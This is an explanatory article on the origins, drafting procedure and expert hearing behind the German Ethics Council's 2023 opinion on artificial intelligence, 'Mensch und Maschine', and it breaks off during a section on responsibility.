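# How the German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion on AI, "Mensch und Maschine", came to be written

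## Why did the President of the Bundestag ask the Ethics Council about AI?

*Mensch und Maschine – Herausforderungen durch Künstliche Intelligenz* ("Humans and Machines – Challenges of Artificial Intelligence") is an opinion on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI) that the German Ethics Council published on 20 March 2023. It examines how people are affected when they hand machines tasks that only humans used to do. The Council is an independent expert body that advises the federal government and the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament. It wrote the opinion after Wolfgang Schäuble, who chaired the parliament as President of the Bundestag, requested one in October 2020.

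### The Council

The Council (*Deutscher Ethikrat* in German) is based on a federal law, the Ethics Council Act, in force since 1 August 2007. *Jahresbericht 2020* (2021), its annual report for the year of Schäuble's request, reprints the Act in full. Under the Act, the Council informs the public and encourages debate, writes opinions and recommendations for lawmakers, and works with ethics bodies abroad. It deals with the ethical, social, scientific, medical and legal questions that arise from research and development, "especially" in the life sciences and their application to human beings. AI is not a life science, but because of the word "especially", an opinion on AI in general seems to stretch the Council's usual field without exceeding its legal remit.

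The Act provides for 26 members, appointed by the President of the Bundestag for four years with one possible reappointment. The Bundestag nominates half of them and the government the other half. Together they must represent a range of ethical views and a range of disciplines, including medicine, natural science, theology, philosophy, economics and law. Members of a federal or state parliament or government may not serve on the Council. The seats are not always all filled. On 30 April 2020 Schäuble appointed 24 people, 11 of them new. Four weeks later they elected Alena Buyx, a specialist in medical and research ethics, as chair.

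Schäuble had formally appointed the Council's members about half a year before he turned to them, but he had no power to instruct them. Members are independent by law, and the Council's rules of procedure add that they take no instructions and answer only to their conscience. The Bundestag funds the Council from its budget, with two million euros in both 2020 and 2021 according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2022). Members receive 500 euros for each meeting they attend, a rate that the then President of the Bundestag fixed in 2008. The President also set up the office that supports the Council, but its staff answer to the Council's chair on matters of substance.

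### The request of October 2020

No letter from Schäuble making the request appears to be public, and his request is known only from the Council's paraphrase. In its annual report for 2020, the Council wrote that he had asked for a multidisciplinary opinion on the ethical questions of the relationship between humans and machines. *Humans and Machines*, the Council's English web page on the project, gives the purpose as "a more fundamental embedding of the political and social discourse".

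That phrase is vague in German too. The likeliest meaning is that politicians were already discussing what AI could do and how to regulate it, and that Schäuble wanted someone to set out the questions about human beings underneath. The Council seems to have understood him this way. It listed four questions that it would take up in response:

- Which differences between humans and machines, in what they are made of and how they function, matter ethically?
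- What do humans and machines have in common, where are they converging or connecting, and how does this change the way people see themselves?
- What are the social, cultural and historical foundations of the relationship, and which values, norms and visions of society lie behind it?
- What part do different ideas of intelligence, reason, autonomy and responsibility play in developing and judging systems that are partly or wholly autonomous?

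The Council meant to apply its answers to particular fields, including medicine, communication, education and democracy. These are the Council's words, and without Schäuble's original text there is no way to tell how closely they follow his.

There is no record of where the idea came from. Schäuble met the Council's leaders twice in 2020 before making the request. On 9 March he gave a dinner for the outgoing board and one representative of each party in the Bundestag, where they discussed the Council's past work and its prospects. On 19 August he received Buyx and two of her deputies. According to the Council, the new board's introductory visits that year dealt mainly with the Covid-19 pandemic, but also with the Council's current projects. An opinion on AI could have come up at either meeting, and either Schäuble or the Council could have suggested it, but the annual report does not mention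 whether it came up or who suggested it.

### What parliament had already done

The Council cites two Study Commissions (*Enquete-Kommissionen*) as background to the request. These are temporary bodies in which members of parliament and outside experts study a broad issue together. The Bundestag set up both in its 2017–2021 term, one on vocational training in the digital world of work and the other on AI as a whole. The AI commission is much more relevant to what Schäuble wanted.

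Schröder and Röspel (2020) compiled excerpts from the AI commission's report, with an account of how the commission had worked. Lothar Schröder had been a member of the commission as an expert from the trade union ver.di, and René Röspel as a Social Democratic member of parliament. They chose the excerpts for a trade union audience, so the selection focuses more on work, but they reproduced the text unaltered.

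The commission's 19 members of parliament and 19 experts held 94 meetings over two years, including those of its project groups. Its report runs to about 800 pages and includes 71 dissenting opinions on particular points. Six project groups wrote about AI, one each on the economy, the state, health, mobility and the media, and one on work, education and research. A general part covered themes common to all six, such as data, discrimination, risk, law and ethics.

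The commission dealt mainly with "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks that were already in use or that its members thought realistic within a few years. In 2020 they saw no system that came close to human abilities, and they thought one was very unlikely to arrive in the short or medium term.

Much of the result was practical advice to the legislator. The commission wanted Germany to press for a common European approach to risk, with certification and approval procedures, and it suggested examining whether deliberately re-identifying people from anonymised data should be a crime. It also concluded that learning systems whose workings remain opaque are unsuitable for decisions where a public official has discretion, because German courts must be able to review what the state does and need to know the reasons for such decisions. Under the law at the time, an authority could fully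 automate a decision only if the law fixed the outcome in advance and a statute expressly allowed the automation.

The commission also addressed the deeper questions. It asked what our idea of being human is in a world pervaded by AI. It held that only a human can bear responsibility, and it warned against expecting the same of a machine's "learning" or "judging" as of a person's. The Council later set itself similar questions, and both bodies examined AI in health, education and communication.

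The request mainly gave ethics more weight. In the commission's report, which was aimed at legislation, ethics was one theme among many. Schäuble asked for an opinion devoted to it from a body that included philosophers and theologians but no politicians. Choosing the Council may also have had an advantage that none of the documents mention. Of the commission's 38 members, 19 belonged to the parties that would fight over any AI law, while the Council could consider the subject at some distance from those parties.

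The Bundestag published the commission's report on 28 October 2020, the same month Schäuble made his request. He may have turned to the Council because he read the report and found its foundations thin, but this is a guess. The Council gives only the month of the request, so it is unclear even whether the report came first.

### What the Council had already done

By then the Council had been dealing with digital technology for at least three years. On 21 June 2017 it devoted its annual conference in Berlin to autonomous systems. In the transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Autonome Systeme. Wie intelligente Maschinen uns verändern* (2017) ("Autonomous Systems. How Intelligent Machines Change Us"), Peter Dabrock, then the chair, opens by asking whether the audience would get into a self-driving car or let a robot nurse them. He also asks who is responsible for what an autonomous system does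 when its user hardly takes part in the decision. Dabrock wondered whether people give something away about themselves by uncritically adopting terms like "autonomous systems" and "intelligent machines". He pointed out that the subtitle asked how such machines change us, and no longer whether they do.

The programme went well beyond the life sciences. Henning Kagermann of acatech, the German academy of engineering sciences, described how training on data was replacing programming, though the resulting systems are hard to explain. Separate forums covered self-driving cars, medical machines and care robots, the connected home, and autonomous weapons. The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin gave the main lecture on responsibility, having stepped in at short notice for the legal scholar Udo Di Fabio. Nida-Rümelin was not yet a member of the Council. Schäuble appointed him in April 2020, and the members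 made him a deputy chair in May, so he was on the board when the request arrived.

Also in 2017, the Council published an opinion on big data and health, whose subtitle presents control over one's own data as a way of shaping one's freedom. It then turned to robots in nursing care. The Deutscher Ethikrat's newsletter, *Infobrief* (2019), reported more than 600 registrations for a conference on the subject on 26 June 2019. Visitors could see the technology on a practical course at the venue. The Council used what it learned there in an opinion, *Robotik für gute Pflege* ("Robotics for Good Care").

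That opinion is the nearest thing to a forerunner of the one on AI. The Council judged that robots could improve the lives of people in care and the work of their carers, but only under certain conditions. Robots must not replace relationships between people, nobody should use them against the will of those giving or receiving care or merely to raise efficiency, and the people affected should help develop them. The Council valued robots more for helping people keep or regain their independence than for making up for missing staff. Buyx (2023) raised the concern about replacement much more broadly when she presented the finished AI opinion to the press, saying in *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“* that AI must not replace human beings.

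The care opinion came out on 10 March 2020, the date on the Deutscher Ethikrat's press release, *Chancen für die Pflege durch verantwortliche Nutzung von Robotik* (2020) ("Opportunities for Care through Responsible Use of Robotics"). Buyx, at the press conference, and the Deutscher Ethikrat, in the introduction to the AI opinion, both mistakenly dated it to 2019. The conference of June 2019 may explain the error. The care opinion therefore appeared one day after Schäuble's dinner with the outgoing board and only seven months before his request.

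Both earlier opinions dealt mainly with health. Schäuble's request was not limited to health, and in responding to it the Council went further than it had before. The 2017 conference had covered machines in general, but it produced no recommendations that the members had to agree on.

### A request or a formal commission?

Under section 2(3) of the Ethics Council Act, the Council draws up opinions by its own decision or on a commission (*Auftrag*) from the Bundestag or the federal government. The Act does not provide for a request from the President of the Bundestag. It refers to the President elsewhere, for instance as the person who appoints the members and sets their allowances, so its drafters could have specified that the President alone may commission an opinion if they had wanted that. On an ordinary reading, a commission "from the Bundestag" comes from the parliament as a body, and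 the Council's account of the request mentions no decision by parliament.

The Council's wording also suggests that it chose the subject itself, with some encouragement from Schäuble. It consistently refers to his *Bitte*, or request, in its annual reports and in the introduction to the opinion. At the press conference, Buyx explained that the Council had taken up AI because the technology now reaches almost everyone and keeps getting better, and that it was "also" responding to Schäuble.

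But the choice of word is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Council does not consistently distinguish an *Auftrag* (commission) from a *Bitte* (request). On 30 April 2020 the health minister, Jens Spahn, asked it to examine certificates of immunity to Covid-19. The Council called this an *Auftrag* in the introduction to its annual report and a *Bitte* later in the same report. In December 2021 it wrote a recommendation on compulsory vaccination under what it called a joint *Auftrag* from the federal government and the state premiers, although the Act gives the premiers no right to commission anything.

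In a press statement issued under Monika Landgraf's name, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where the Council member Armin Grunwald works, described the AI opinion's origin even more loosely, as "initiated by the German Bundestag", with Schäuble's participation. That may be shorthand for a request by the parliament's President.

The legal basis for the opinion was most likely the Council's own decision, which Schäuble prompted. This conclusion relies more on the text of the Act than on any known statement by Schäuble or the Council about the legal basis. It is unclear whether he invoked section 2(3), and whether he had consulted the parties in the Bundestag or acted alone.

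The President's reasons for asking made little difference to the Council's work. The Council is equally independent whether or not an opinion is commissioned, and it must send every opinion to the Bundestag and the government before publication. The Act sets no deadline, even for a commissioned opinion. The Council took almost two and a half years to write this one, and by the time it finished, Germany had elected a new Bundestag and Schäuble was no longer its President.

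## Who drafted the opinion, and how was it adopted?

The Council gave the drafting to a working group of its own members, called "Mensch und Maschine" like the eventual opinion. In its annual report for 2021, the Deutscher Ethikrat lists Judith Simon as the group's spokesperson (*Sprecherin*), the member who leads a group and presents its draft to the full Council. Julian Nida-Rümelin was her deputy. The Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2022* (2023) and *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024) list both in the same positions.

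### Simon and Nida-Rümelin

Simon holds the chair for ethics in information technology at the University of Hamburg. According to the Deutscher Ethikrat, she joined the Council in 2018 to replace a member who had left early, so her first four-year term ended while the group was still at work. Bundestag President Bärbel Bas reappointed her from 1 July 2022. The philosopher Nida-Rümelin ranked below Simon in the group, although he outranked her in the Council as one of its deputy chairs throughout the drafting.

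People sometimes describe Simon and Nida-Rümelin as co-leaders of the working group (*Arbeitsgruppe*, or AG), probably because of how Buyx introduced them at the press conference where the Council presented the opinion. She called Simon "AG-Sprecherin" (spokesperson of the working group) and Nida-Rümelin "stellvertretender Vorsitzender und AG-Sprecher". In German, "stellvertretender" (deputy) can apply to both nouns, so his title can mean either "deputy chair and spokesperson" or "deputy chair and deputy spokesperson". The annual reports use the second meaning. Buyx was clearer about Simon's role at a public hearing two years earlier. In the transcript, the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021), she calls Simon the head of the group (*AG-Leiterin*), and Simon introduces herself as its spokesperson.

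### The members

Sixteen people belonged to the group in 2021, counting Simon and Nida-Rümelin. The Deutscher Ethikrat prints the members' doctoral titles, which give a rough idea of their disciplines:

- Philosophy and other humanities: Judith Simon, Julian Nida-Rümelin, Carl Friedrich Gethmann, Muna Tatari
- Theology: Petra Bahr (a regional bishop), Franz-Josef Bormann, Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl
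- Natural sciences: Hans-Ulrich Demuth, Sigrid Graumann (who has a second doctorate in the humanities), Armin Grunwald, Ursula Klingmüller, Susanne Schreiber
- Law: Steffen Augsberg, Frauke Rostalski (who also has a second doctorate in the humanities)
- Medicine: Alena Buyx

Academic titles are not always a reliable guide to a member's field. Grunwald took his doctorate in the natural sciences but is a professor of the philosophy and ethics of technology. Bahr is listed with a doctorate in theology in the 2021 report and with one in philosophy in the two later reports. Even so, about half the group clearly came from the humanities and theology. Nobody had an engineering doctorate, and the group invited outside experts to explain the technology at a hearing on 25 February 2021.

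The Council's membership had changed shortly before that hearing. Gethmann's term ended on 13 February 2021 and Grunwald's began the next day. Besides his professorship, Grunwald headed the office that assesses the consequences of new technology for the Bundestag, so he had long experience of advising parliament on such questions. According to the Council's published transcript, he attended his first meeting, which included the hearing, by video from a train. He had received his appointment only the week before and warned his colleagues that he might not be fully available for some months.

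Gethmann stayed in the group as an external member, a status that the Council's rules of procedure do not provide for. Under the rules, working groups are formed from the Council's own members but can call in experts, which was probably the basis for keeping him. The Council did the same for Andreas Kruse, who left the Council in March 2022 and remained in the working group on suicide. Gethmann could help write the AI opinion but could no longer vote on it.

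The Deutscher Ethikrat's list of the group's members for 2022 adds Helmut Frister, a lawyer who was leading the group on suicide. The 2023 list drops him and adds Annette Riedel, whose doctorate is in the humanities. Frister's brief appearance could be an editing mistake, since both lists also name Gräb-Schmidt twice. If the lists are otherwise correct, the group had 17 members in each of those years.

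A member's ties to technology companies would be an obvious concern for an opinion on AI. Under the rules at the time, members had to tell the chair or a deputy chair if they might have a conflict of interest. If the member and the chair or deputy chair could not agree on whether there was one, the rest of the Council decided in the member's absence. The Council has since tightened its rules, and under the version dated 21 March 2025, every member must submit a declaration of interests at the start of the term, which the Council publishes (German Ethics Council, 2025).

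### From draft to opinion

The Council was working under rules of procedure dated 13 December 2018, which it reprinted in its annual report for 2021. Under section 9, the Council can form working groups to prepare a topic, and each group chooses its own spokesperson. Schäuble therefore had no say in who led the work. Buyx could take part in the choice as a member of the group, but being chair of the Council did not entitle her to make it alone.

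The group met in private, because working group meetings are never public. Meetings of the plenary, which consists of all Council members, are normally public under section 6, though a majority of the Council can decide to close them. Members and staff have a legal duty to keep closed deliberations confidential. The minutes record only results, and the Council has to publish them only for public meetings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the minutes who wrote which chapter or what the members argued about. The Council also gives no separate figure for how often this group met. All its groups together, including those that planned conferences, met more than 40 times in each of 2021 and 2022.

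The Council's office finds and evaluates scientific literature for the members, and its duties include writing contributions to publications, so the members did not have to write the whole opinion themselves. In 2021 the office had ten staff, including four academic officers, one of whom arrived only in August. The Council's staff list doesn't show who worked on which opinion, so it is hard to judge how much of this one they wrote.

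Once a group has a draft, its spokesperson presents it to the plenary, which normally meets once a month. Members receive the papers for a regular meeting at least ten days in advance. Section 10 requires the plenary to discuss the draft orally before adopting it. Members can vote at the meeting or, if a majority of those present agree, afterwards in writing or electronically. The plenary seems to have discussed the AI opinion more than once, since the Deutscher Ethikrat reported that during 2022 the group's debates increasingly took place in the plenary as well.

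How large a majority the opinion needed is less clear. The Council ordinarily decides by a majority of the members present, and more than half of all members must be present. For opinions, however, its rules refer to a special procedure in an annex, which the Council left out when it reprinted the rules in its annual reports for 2021 and 2023.

In 2023, the working group included 16 of the Council's 24 members, and 13 members made a quorum, so the group had enough votes to adopt its own draft if the ordinary voting rule applied. The plenary was probably a weaker check on the group than one would expect from the procedure, because most of the people judging the draft had helped to prepare it. The other eight members could still object, and members of the group were free to vote differently from one another.

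After adoption, the Bundestag and the government receive an advance copy of the opinion, but they cannot amend or block it, and the Council decides when and how to publish. Politicians could also learn about the work before adoption, because the Council sends both institutions its meeting agendas and can invite their members to particular discussions. It also planned to talk to members of parliament about AI, among other subjects, at an evening event on 11 May 2022, about ten months before the opinion appeared.

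### Dissent and the date of adoption

Under section 7(3) of the Act, members who disagree with an opinion can express their view in it, and section 10 of the rules sets out how. If an opinion contains competing positions or recommendations, the Council prints the names of the members who support each one. It does not name those who abstain. Members who reject the majority's decision can also demand a separate statement (*Sondervotum*), which the Council must attach.

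The German Ethics Council later changed these rules too. Since 2025 it has been able to leave out the names in exceptional cases. It also expects members who want to disagree with the majority in the media to explain their position beforehand, both within the Council and in the opinion. Names were still compulsory when it adopted the AI opinion, so any split over a recommendation should be visible in the text.

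There was probably no formal dissent, though the evidence is indirect. In their prepared statements for the press conference, Buyx, Simon and Nida-Rümelin presented the results as the Council's own and mentioned no disagreement. The Council's account of the opinion in its annual report for 2023 mentions none either. A summary can easily omit disagreements, but when the Council summarised its opinion on suicide the year before, it reported that members disagreed on whether minors could ever receive help to end their lives, and on how much weight to give a request made in advance. If members had been similarly divided over AI, the annual report would probably have mentioned it.

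The plenary most likely adopted the text between January and March 2023. The Deutscher Ethikrat counts two opinions as finalised in 2022, on the pandemic and on suicide. It lists the AI opinion, already under its final title, among the publications planned for the first quarter of 2023. Riedel's appearance in the group in 2023 also fits with work continuing into that year. But "finalised" may mean published, in which case the plenary could have voted in late 2022.

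### Why it took two and a half years

The Council began work on AI at the end of 2020. While preparing the opinion, it was also dealing with the Covid-19 pandemic and with assisted suicide, which had become an urgent legal question in February 2020, when the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a ban on repeatedly providing such assistance. Some of the Council's pandemic texts were ad hoc recommendations, short papers that it adopts by a faster procedure when a matter is urgent. They require a majority of all members, not only of those present.

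| Date | AI | Pandemic and suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn and winter 2020 | Schäuble makes his request in October; work begins | Two public hearings on suicide |
| February 2021 | Grunwald joins; hearing with technical experts | Ad hoc recommendation on rules for vaccinated people; Council sets up the group on suicide |
| November and December 2021 | Drafting | Two ad hoc recommendations on compulsory vaccination |
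| April 2022 | Drafting; more discussion in the plenary during the year | Opinion on the pandemic |
| September 2022 | Drafting and discussion | Opinion on suicide |
| November 2022 | Drafting and discussion | Ad hoc recommendation on young people's mental health |
| March 2023 | Publication | |

The same people did much of this work. According to the lists that the Deutscher Ethikrat published for 2021, 11 of the 16 people in the AI group also belonged to the group on the pandemic, including Simon and Nida-Rümelin. Seven belonged to the group on suicide, and six belonged to all three. Graumann led the pandemic group and served in the other two. Demuth, Gethmann, Grunwald and Tatari were the only members of the AI group who belonged to neither of the others.

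The Deutscher Ethikrat has acknowledged that the pandemic put it under strain. In the first two years of the pandemic it issued almost as many ad hoc recommendations as it had since introducing the format in 2014. It wrote that this pace badly suited a body that normally meets once a month, and that members sometimes could not fully argue out their disagreements before a text appeared. The Council was describing the effect on its pandemic texts and drew no connection to the AI opinion. It is reasonable to infer, though, that the strain also slowed the work on AI, since many members were involved in both.

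The resulting delay may also have been fairly short. In an outlook evidently written around the start of 2022, the German Ethics Council expected to complete its opinions on suicide and AI in the second half of that year. It published the opinion on suicide in September and the one on AI less than three months after the end of the year. By early 2022, then, the Council was already planning on roughly two years of work, although it could have included time lost to the pandemic in 2021 in that forecast.

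The Council worked on its opinion on suicide under much the same conditions, and took about two years from the first hearings to publication, some months less than for the AI opinion. Parliament was debating a new law on assisted suicide, which gave the Council a reason to finish, while nothing comparable seems to have depended on the date of the AI opinion. The AI opinion was also very broad, combining a philosophical analysis with studies of four fields, and ran to some 300 pages by Buyx's account. It would probably have taken a long time even without the pandemic.

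The opinion appeared in the middle of the public debate that the chatbot ChatGPT had started after its release in November 2022. The Council later wrote that the timing could not have been better. If it had finished in early autumn 2022, the opinion would have come out before ChatGPT.

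## What did outside experts tell the Council?

The Council questioned four scientists on 25 February 2021, early in its work on AI. The public hearing, "Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen" ("Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Interfaces"), took place online as part of a plenary session. Each expert spoke for 15 to 20 minutes and took questions, and a 90-minute discussion followed. Simon, the working group's spokesperson, moderated. The public could watch a livestream and comment on Twitter, but only the Council's side asked questions. That side included Gethmann, whose membership had just ended and who questioned all four experts.

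In the programme, the Deutscher Ethikrat set out four questions in advance:

- What are the important differences between humans and machines, in their material and functional features?
- Which common features, convergences and interfaces between the two can people already observe or expect?
- What part do different concepts of intelligence play in developing and judging systems that are partly or wholly autonomous?
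- Which ethical challenges arise in particular fields of research and practice?

The first three questions resemble ones the Council had listed in response to Schäuble's request. The Council left out the social, cultural and historical foundations of the relationship, on which these experts had no special knowledge, and asked about practice instead. It had also asked at least two of the experts beforehand about "strong" AI, which roughly means a machine with humanlike intelligence rather than skill only at particular tasks.

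All four worked at German universities or public research institutes, two of them in Tübingen. None spoke for a company, although Matthias Bethge had co-founded three start-ups and, according to his biography, was an Amazon Scholar from 2019 to 2021. The experts described the AI of early 2021, and the systems of 2026 are far more capable.

### Bias, fairness and explanations

Ulrike von Luxburg began by demystifying machine learning, whose theory she researches at the University of Tübingen. To build a system that detects skin cancer, developers collect images that doctors have labelled as healthy or cancerous. An algorithm then searches a large set of mathematical functions for one that gives the right answers on those images. She calls this essentially optimisation and statistics in the transcript published by the Deutscher Ethikrat.

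Her main message was that some of what people demand of AI is impossible in principle, and that five more years of research would not help. She started with bias, saying that a neutral AI will never exist. A program that had learned from journalists' texts completed the pairing "man – surgeon, woman – ?" with "nurse", and "man – programmer, woman – ?" with "housewife". Developers can correct some of this bias, but no technique prevents it automatically.

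Fairness is harder still, because its definitions conflict. Von Luxburg's example was COMPAS, American software that scores how likely offenders are to commit another crime, to help decide whether they should stay in custody. Its maker could point out that a score of 8 meant the same for a Black person as for a white one, but a disproportionate number of the people the system treated unfairly were Black. Mathematicians have proved that such definitions exclude one another, and building in any one of them makes the system less accurate. Somebody therefore has to choose a definition, and von Luxburg did not think engineers should make that choice.

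Gethmann found this too pessimistic. He argued that people could agree on what is fair if they considered one setting at a time. A bank may reasonably look at whether applicants have repaid earlier loans, while a lottery might be a fairer way to allocate university places. Von Luxburg accepted that some cases are easier, but said that in others, such as COMPAS, the dispute is about the definition of fairness itself.

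The finished opinion agrees with both of them. In its summary, the Council accepts that developers cannot always meet different fairness goals at the same time. It wants ethical and political decisions about which criteria apply to be made democratically for each context, not left to developers. This does not prove that the hearing changed anybody's mind, because the dispute over COMPAS was already public and Gethmann went on to help write the opinion.

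The agreement is looser on a related example. Von Luxburg had read that a job centre was considering sorting unemployed people by how easy they would be to place in work. She objected that the data would carry old patterns forward, such as women working part-time and migrants in low-skilled jobs. The Council discusses an Austrian system of this kind but reports a different criticism, that the system puts saving money ahead of what each person needs.

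The Council and von Luxburg were further apart on whether people can trace how a system reaches a decision. Grunwald worried that people might be like the ancient Greeks before the oracle at Delphi, able only to believe or disbelieve. Von Luxburg replied that making the algorithm transparent would not work, because any explanation simplifies it, which introduces another bias, and a company can manipulate the explanation. A firm required to show whether it considered applicants' sex could give a convincing but wrong explanation. She preferred to make the testing transparent. She said passengers do not need to understand an aircraft engine if they can rely on inspectors to have tested it properly, but no such procedures existed for machine learning.

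Like von Luxburg, the Council wants testing and certification, at least for AI in medicine and schools, but it has more faith in explanations than she did. It says people should have access to the basis for decisions that interfere heavily with their lives, and doctors should be able to explain the basic functions of any system whose advice could have serious consequences. The Council concedes that even specialists with full access to the code cannot completely follow what a trained system does. But it treats choosing and applying methods of explanation as a technical challenge, whereas von Luxburg saw a limit that no method would remove.

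She was firmest about courts. When Simon asked where she would rule out machine learning, she said that no algorithm should decide whether someone goes to prison, and that she could hardly live with it if her own daughter went to jail that way. It did not reassure her that the software only advises the judge, because she suspected that a judge who gets a warning from the system just before lunch would simply go along with it.

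The Council calls this danger automation bias and returns to it throughout the summary. It proposes examining whether officials should have to justify following a machine's recommendation, rather than justify departing from it. Von Luxburg had described the problem but had not suggested this remedy.

### Machines that adapt

Bethge, who works on both neuroscience and machine learning, was more hopeful. He described how successive game-playing programs from DeepMind needed less and less human knowledge. AlphaGo had built on human judgements of positions in the board game Go. AlphaZero did without them, and after four hours of training on a very large computer it beat the best conventional chess program. MuZero learned even the rules itself. Bethge cited predictions of how proteins fold as evidence that the same approach was now useful in science.

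He also described how fragile the systems were. Someone could alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice, and a program would classify it as an ostrich. A program that had learned from pictures of cows on grass could fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Machines also needed huge amounts of data, whereas people often change their whole view of something after one or two experiences.

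Bethge argued that people and nature have had to adapt to machines since the Industrial Revolution, such as workers to the assembly line and fields to big harvesters. Machines that cope better with variety, he said, could reverse this. Schlögl-Flierl thought he wanted people to adapt to machines and asked whether that was really desirable. Bethge answered that he wanted machines to adapt to people.

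The Council is warier than Bethge in its summary. It accepts that AI can widen what people are able to do, but warns that digital technology can also pressure them to adapt and close off options they used to have. Bethge presented his reversal as a hope, so the two views are compatible, but the Council did not adopt that hope.

### Speech, sensors and personal data

Tanja Schultz, a computer scientist at the University of Bremen, explained how machines pick up human speech. Her team had begun 15 years earlier with electrodes on the face, which record the activity of the muscles people use to talk. These muscles move the same way when someone only mouths the words, so a person could make a silent phone call, or speak again after losing their voice to throat cancer.

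The team then turned to brain signals, using data from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The patients read texts aloud while the researchers recorded both the sound and the brain activity, and a program learned which patterns of activity went with which sounds. Schultz showed the Council a video of a newer system that voices words as a person imagines saying them. She said nobody outside her group had seen the video, and she hoped the system would help people who are fully conscious but cannot move or speak.

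The same progress in sensors worried her. In the previous 18 months, companies had brought out rings, glasses and earphones that connect to services such as Amazon's Alexa. People give up their personal data in exchange for these services, often without knowing what the devices record. They also give up other people's data, because the microphones pick up everyone within earshot.

When Schlögl-Flierl asked where AI should and should not be used, Schultz feared that the question hardly arose any more, since nobody could stop companies from using it wherever they liked. She wanted public research to set a different example by being open and giving people control of their data. She also wanted the reasons for an AI system's decisions always to be clear. Von Luxburg had told the Council that morning that this was not reliably possible, but nobody discussed the contradiction.

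Schultz warned that schools in China were already measuring pupils' brain activity on a large scale to see how distracted they were. In the summary of its opinion, the Council considers a closely related practice, using video and audio to monitor attention in class, and finds the technology available at the time unjustifiable. The summary does not discuss brain measurements.

According to the German Ethics Council, some members were open to such monitoring in future if it demonstrably helped pupils learn and did not intrude too far, while others wanted to ban it from schools. The Council was therefore less united than its annual report and the prepared statements for the press conference suggest.

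### Reading and changing memories

Stefan Remy, a physician who heads the Leibniz Institute for Neurobiology in Magdeburg, spoke about devices inside the brain. Early electrodes could follow up to eight nerve cells at once, and the newest could follow as many as 10,000 of the roughly 86 billion in the human brain. To show how little scientists understood about memory, he put up a large blue circle for what they would need to know and a small white dot for what they knew, though he later said the dot was too big.

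Remy thought that scientists could learn to read memories in the foreseeable future, even without understanding how memory works, because machine learning can match patterns of brain activity to the content of memories. But without a proper model of the brain, nobody could predict the result of changing a memory, because a single stimulus can alter the connections between cells, and each cell takes part in many memories. Interfering with memories of a person's own life could permanently change who that person is.

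He was suspicious of companies such as Elon Musk's Neuralink, which talked about treating disease but also about telepathy and better memory for healthy people. He feared that these companies were using patients as a pretext and that the benefits would go to the privileged. In the discussion he asked who would be responsible for the decisions of someone whose personality an implant had altered.

The summary includes hardly any of this. The Council studied medicine, schools, public communication and public administration, and its section on medicine deals with diagnosis, surgical robots and therapy apps. It mentions the merging of humans and machines only briefly, as an aim of transhumanism, the movement to overcome human limits through technology.

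Members showed considerable interest at the hearing. Kruse, who had worked with Schultz on technology for people with dementia, urged the Council to feature such uses prominently in the opinion. Schultz reported that her team could detect changes in speech ten years before dementia set in, using interviews with more than a thousand people over two decades. The summary mentions neither dementia nor speech technology for paralysed patients, probably because the Council had chosen to write about fields where AI was already affecting many people or soon would.

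### Can machines be intelligent?

The experts disagreed most about whether machines are intelligent. Von Luxburg saw "no intelligence far and wide". She said that a computer that makes a brilliant move in Go has only searched differently from a human, but people are astonished and conclude that it must be intelligent. She preferred the terms "machine learning" or "algorithms" because "AI" makes people imagine a person on the other side.

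Schultz said that existing systems already met the definition of weak AI and outperformed people in some areas. Strong AI did not exist yet, but she believed, and sometimes feared, that it was possible. She cited other scientists' average estimate that it would take 20 to 40 years. She was cautious because the learning methods of the time were so unlike how humans learn. Google was training speech recognition on 100,000 hours of recordings, and she estimated that a child who needed that much would be 20 before understanding speech.

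Remy thought that strong AI could result if scientists copied the brain exactly and gave the copy a human's development and experience. Demuth, a member with a doctorate in the natural sciences, doubted that any computer could simulate the countless molecules involved. Remy found the complexity overwhelming but not prohibitive, since a model needs only the parts that matter for how the brain functions.

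Bethge avoided the term and asked what a system can do. He saw no difference in principle between human and machine creativity, but large differences in practice.

Nida-Rümelin thought the experts were answering different questions. He argued that if strong AI means software that really perceives, feels and understands, then a system that only imitates this does not qualify, however good the imitation. Schultz asked whether optimising a system to make its users feel as good as possible would not be close to empathy. Nida-Rümelin replied that it might only be a simulation of empathy, and Schultz agreed. Von Luxburg added that Facebook already tries to keep its users content, which it measures by how long they stay, and that nobody would call that empathy.

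Bethge, not satisfied, asked how Nida-Rümelin could know whether Bethge himself felt anything or was only behaving as if he did. Nida-Rümelin replied that judging by behaviour alone leads to absurd results. By that standard, a person trained never to show pain would have none, and a population of viruses would count as intelligent because it adapts so cleverly. Bethge answered that a virus, unlike an intelligent system, doesn't build a model of the world to plan with. For him, intelligence meant processing information and building such models, while consciousness was a separate matter, important for ethics but not for intelligence.

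The Council sided with Nida-Rümelin. It defines strong AI as going beyond even a perfect simulation of human thinking and having mental states, insight and emotions. In the summary, it says that theoretical preconceptions explain the tendency to infer intelligence when a machine matches human performance. Nida-Rümelin had objected to more or less the same inference in Bethge's approach. The Council also calls the word "intelligence" in "artificial intelligence" a metaphor, which fits von Luxburg's view.

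But the Council went further than von Luxburg. She was talking about current algorithms and said she did not know whether that would change. The Council doubts that a machine could ever have human reason, because it regards such reason as inseparable from having a body and living among other people. None of the four experts had ruled out that possibility for the future, and Schultz and Remy had expressly called strong AI possible. The Council was entitled to disagree, since whether a perfect simulation of thought counts as thought is a philosophical question. Still, its scepticism about the future came more from its own philosophy than from the technical evidence it had heard.

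### Can machines be responsible?

Schlögl-Flierl asked all four experts who is responsible for what, to whom and by what standard. They took the question to be about researchers' responsibility. Bethge described a doctoral student who was developing a program to find a given object in a picture. The data included many military objects, and the student gave up the project for fear that armies would be the main users. Bethge still wanted to understand how such searches work, and concluded that researchers should choose test problems with a clear benefit, such as finding missing people.

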